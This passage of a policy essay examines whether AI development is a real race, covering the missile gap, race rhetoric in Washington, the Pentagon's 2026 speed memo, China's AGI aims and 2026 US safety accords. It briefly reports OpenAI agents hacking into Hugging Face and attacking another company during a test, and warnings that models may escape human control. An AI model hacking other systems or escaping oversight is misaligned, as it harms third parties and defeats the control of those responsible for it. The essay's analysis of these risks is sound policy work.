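In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the access Altman promised. OpenAI grants only the access each evaluation needs, which is less than an employee would have. A promise is easier to match than to keep, so a competitor's pledge may affect a company's announcements more than its conduct. Still, the four groups will see far more than outside testers could in a few days with a finished model. Commercial rivalry seems to have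 helped, although OpenAI also had to meet commitments to the White House.

### Room to choose under competition

OpenAI hasn't been equally careful each time a rival was close, which suggests that competition alone doesn't determine how careful a company is. In 2024 it reportedly fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week so that it could launch before Google, but in 2026 it abandoned a model while competing with Anthropic for developers. Both rivals were American, so national rivalry can't easily explain the difference.

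The comparison is imperfect. By 2026 OpenAI's models were more capable and its agents had already hacked into Hugging Face, so it had more reason to be careful. Anthropic's conduct was also mixed, since it dropped its promise about unsafe models in February 2026 but later delayed training new models.

These changes suggest that a company in a fierce commercial race has some room to choose how careful to be, but they can't show how careful it would be without the race. Even if competition had halved the safety work behind each of these decisions, the record would look much the same. Measuring the effect of competition would require a comparison group outside the race, like the protein consortia, and there is no such group among frontier AI developers.

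## How governments use the idea of a race, and when they hold back

Governments can add to the pressure on AI companies by treating AI as a race between nations. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes other countries feel threatened and cooperation look naive. An actual race gives competitors a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Finally, the winner might gain far too much power over everyone else.

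The evidence for these dangers is uneven. American officials constantly talk about a race, but it is much less clear that the United States and China are racing towards the same goal. Nobody has won yet, so there is no evidence of how a winner would behave.

### The missile gap

Governments have misjudged races before. In late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had deployed two. A secret American estimate in 1961 put the United States ahead, with about forty missiles to the Soviet Union's four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022).

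Part of the error arose because analysts projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians treated this as a forecast of how many it would build. The Pentagon did not start reporting the likely number until January 1960.

Several people also gained from the mistake. The Air Force had a stronger case for funding if the threat was large, and John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his campaign for president. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the real number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed.

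The Bulletin article argues that the United States rushed to build missiles it didn't need for deterrence, and so hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It makes a similar point about the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who worked on it feared that Germany would build one first, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The article accepts that the scientists were right to go ahead, given what they knew at the time.

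Governments can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. So although the missile gap shows the need for better intelligence, it doesn't justify assuming that China is behind.

AI is easier to judge than Soviet missiles were in one respect, because anyone can download and test China's best open-weight models. It is harder to judge in other respects, because a company can keep its strongest model private, a government can fake or exaggerate a breakthrough, and satellite photographs can't show how a government intends to use its computers.

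At least one warning about China's intentions seems to have had little evidence behind it. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that an official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

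### How the race argument works in Washington

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Much of it aims to remove obstacles for companies by cutting regulations and speeding up permits for data centres and chip factories. But the official summary also lists some safety work, including research on how to understand and control AI systems, and tests of frontier models for national-security risks.

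Politicians and companies often use the race as an argument against regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two law professors, collects examples.

Vice President Vance has warned that if the United States pauses for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI that China controls. Senator Ted Cruz has said the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

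Companies made the same argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's plan, and gave competition with China as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

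American officials have also used the idea of a race to argue for opposite policies on chip exports. The Biden administration used it to justify export controls, on the theory that China must not reach AGI first. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued that winning means getting the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips abroad. Anthropic has supported tighter controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called them misguided.

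It is harder to tell how much the argument has increased public spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the software companies Palantir and Scale AI warned about China and won large defence contracts. But AI was also becoming more useful, so the request might have grown anyway. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In the 1980s, DARPA officials similarly used Japan to win money from Congress without believing that Japan was ahead.

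Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation also funded two of the research organisations that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's export controls.

It is less clear whether race talk persuades the public. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a 2018 experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Some Americans read an article urging the country to stay ahead of China, and others read a warning about the dangers of an arms race. The call to stay ahead had little effect on support for military AI spending, but the warning reduced that support. However, everyone in the experiment had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of that idea by itself.

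The experiment is also weak evidence about 2026, since it took place years before ChatGPT. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. This suggests the public is less convinced than politicians that speed is necessary, but Gallup didn't test whether mentioning China would have changed people's answers.

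### Speed in the Pentagon

The armed forces have prioritized speed more than the rest of the government has. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a January memorandum to the Pentagon's leaders, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

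Hegseth requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must make this a main criterion when they choose a model. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Hegseth lists testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules among the possible "blockers".

Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use". This conflicted with Anthropic's limits on military use of its models.

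There is a reasonable case for much of this. Soldiers may be worse off with a two-year-old model than with a new one, and the programme includes a chatbot service for three million military and civilian staff, many of whom do office work. But the programme also includes AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The memorandum sets the same 30-day goal for office tools and battle agents, even though an error in choosing a target matters much more than an error in a travel form.

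The memorandum is evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want, but it doesn't show how much testing officials have skipped. It also concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI rather than how quickly companies develop it, so its effect on developers is probably indirect. A company that wants military contracts has a reason to release models often and to put few conditions on their use.

### The case for racing

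The most serious argument for racing is that losing would be dangerous. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly, limit their rivals' access to chips, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that became more democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

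These fears have some basis, since China's police already use AI for surveillance and much more capable systems would make it more thorough. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, at least later, because he started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay. Transformer reports that the fund has grown to more than $1.5 billion and mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to reject it.

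Supporters of racing also argue that a lead gives whoever holds it time to work on safety, as Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. Aschenbrenner thinks a country that is well ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that if some developers care about alignment and learn how to achieve it, everyone should want them to reach dangerous levels of AI before less careful developers do. According to the essay, this was still theoretical because nobody knew how to align such a system.

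The argument about time depends on how big the lead is and whether the leader is willing to use it. At the end of 2026, China's best model is three to nine months behind, depending on the measure. A pause of that length could allow much better testing, but it would use up the whole lead. A government that tells its armed forces to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed seems unlikely to ask companies to give up their lead to be more cautious.

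The political scientist Sarah Kreps offers a different case for speed. She argues that reaching AGI sooner could make relations between states more stable by shortening the period when countries can't tell how close their rivals are and might do something rash. Her essay appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), alongside one by Miles Brundage that warns of disaster from unrestrained competition. Kreps may be right that uncertainty is dangerous, but hurrying also leaves less time to build the inspections and hotlines that would reduce it.

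### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

People who want to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, usually think it would give the country that owns it a decisive advantage over all others. If they are right, China would have a strong reason to stop the United States from building it, by sabotage or force if necessary. A system that could overpower a nuclear-armed state might also be too powerful for its makers to control. Racing is therefore more dangerous the larger the expected advantage, while a smaller advantage would give countries less reason to hurry.

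Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States might lose the race, that the race might cause a war, and that humanity might lose control of what the winner builds. They point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could go into a crisis believing it was stronger. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and an AI race would add to the tension there.

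Rendall and colleagues are cautious about the risk of war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. However, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their argument about the danger of losing control seems more convincing, since OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company during a test, but this is only weak evidence about much more capable systems.

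Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of a race altogether because AI has no finish line. The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, but a country that is ahead in AI this year has to stay ahead next year. They argue that the only way to win for good would be to conquer a rival or permanently disable it, which hardly any supporter of racing says openly.

Arbel and Tokson also think that a leader's progress helps its followers. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, where much of the knowledge is in how to manufacture them. Their argument is therefore stronger for AI models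 than for the chips that run them.

The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is AI that improves itself. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They may be right, but nobody has much evidence yet about how research would progress if AI did nearly all of it.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that moving fast isn't clearly good even for a country that cares only about itself. Companies and governments are racing, but that doesn't prove the prize is worth having. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* objects to the prize, arguing that people who want America to use AI to shape the world's future either assume American values are best or ignore what would be good for others. This is a fair criticism of giving any one country so much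 power, but it doesn't answer people who expect another country to take that power instead. Whether their fear is justified depends largely on what China is trying to do.

### What China wants

RAND's *Full Stack*, a report from June 2025, found that Chinese policymakers were focused on industry rather than on a race to general AI. Transformer's article reaches a similar conclusion, pointing out that the AI Plus plan of August 2025 doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

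Johnson (2025) takes the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation that studies China. Johnson argues that the Communist Party sees advanced general models and their widespread use as two parts of one strategy. The evidence goes back to a 2017 national plan that made general AI models and theory a research goal. In 2020 Beijing's city government and national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city published measures that called for new routes to AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Party's leaders to seize the initiative in AI and "win the advantage".

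This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and that Chinese policy is not purely practical, but it is weaker evidence of a race. Some of Johnson's examples are competitions for companies that apply AI in industry. Johnson also treats the AI Plus plan's support for AI agents and large models as support for a form of AGI, although the plan doesn't use the term. The Chinese word for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which includes ordinary chatbots. And Alibaba's chief executive calling superintelligence the ultimate goal shows what Alibaba wants more clearly than what the Party wants.

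Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, doubts that larger language models will achieve it and thinks an AI needs to act in the physical world. A country that was sure of the method and desperate to be first would probably pursue fewer approaches.

By the same test, the US government doesn't appear to be racing to build AGI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but the government hasn't created one or pooled the country's computing power. In both the United States and China, companies are trying hardest to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to identify the three dangers in 2018, later wrote that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remained one. He added that the real race to AGI is mostly between American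 companies, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

Talk of a race that doesn't exist can start a real one. If American officials keep saying they intend to dominate, Chinese officials have more reason to fear what the United States would do with a lead. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one person's account, but it describes how race talk could make another country less cautious.

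China's position may also be changing. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said its language on this danger was the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

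The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders don't take superintelligence seriously. It could be a step towards cooperation, because a government that fears losing control has a reason to want limits. But a government that comes to believe in superintelligence may also decide it can't let the United States have it first. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that China did not yet appear determined to race.

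### Restraint in 2026

The American government also tried to slow or check its own companies in 2026, mostly by asking them to cooperate. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

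Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described the outcome as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how its testing system works, according to The Information, a technology news site.

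The order was a striking step for a government in a race, since it took a leading American company's best models off the market for almost three weeks. But export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so the order may have been partly an attempt to stay ahead. Because the process is unpublished, it is hard for companies to know what would trigger another withdrawal, and for outsiders to judge whether the reason was good.

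In September the White House went back to a voluntary approach. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord on 29 September. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
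- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

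The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said only that the companies would "aim" to have a board committee meet by that January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

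A deadline is still useful, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access to find anything. The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI, which is Gan's main criticism of it.

The administration presented this restraint as part of its effort to win. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. He then set up a task force to keep America in the lead in it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide. The task force now also meets the companies to discuss whether they are keeping their safety promises.

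| American measure in 2026 | What it asks for | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI strategy, January | The newest models in use within 30 days of release | Yes, Pentagon staff |
| Order on early access, June | Government access before release | No |
| Commerce Department action, June | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Yes, until 1 July |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |

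Some American states have passed laws that do bind companies. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has new rules for approving AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would give legal force to many of the accord's ideas. Voluntary cooperation also carries a legal risk for the companies. Plaintiffs have already sued over their alleged coordination to slow AI development, arguing that competitors may not agree to restrict competition. A law that required the same precautions from everyone would reduce that risk.

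None of these measures applies to Chinese developers, so they do little to reassure anyone who worries that China will use the time to catch up. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were weighing official talks on AI, led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Talks do not bind either country unless they produce an agreement, and an agreement does little if neither side can check that the other is keeping it.

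Compliance with a treaty would be difficult to check. Inspectors could count missile silos, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves an online shop. The Perry World House collection describes traditional arms control as poorly suited to AGI. One alternative it offers is an "AI cartel", in which the leading countries would try to separate military uses from civilian ones. Even without a treaty, the two governments could tell each other about accidents without either losing its place in the race.

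On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, but it cannot enforce what its members agree. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may be negotiating the Compact before it has bound its own companies to similar rules.
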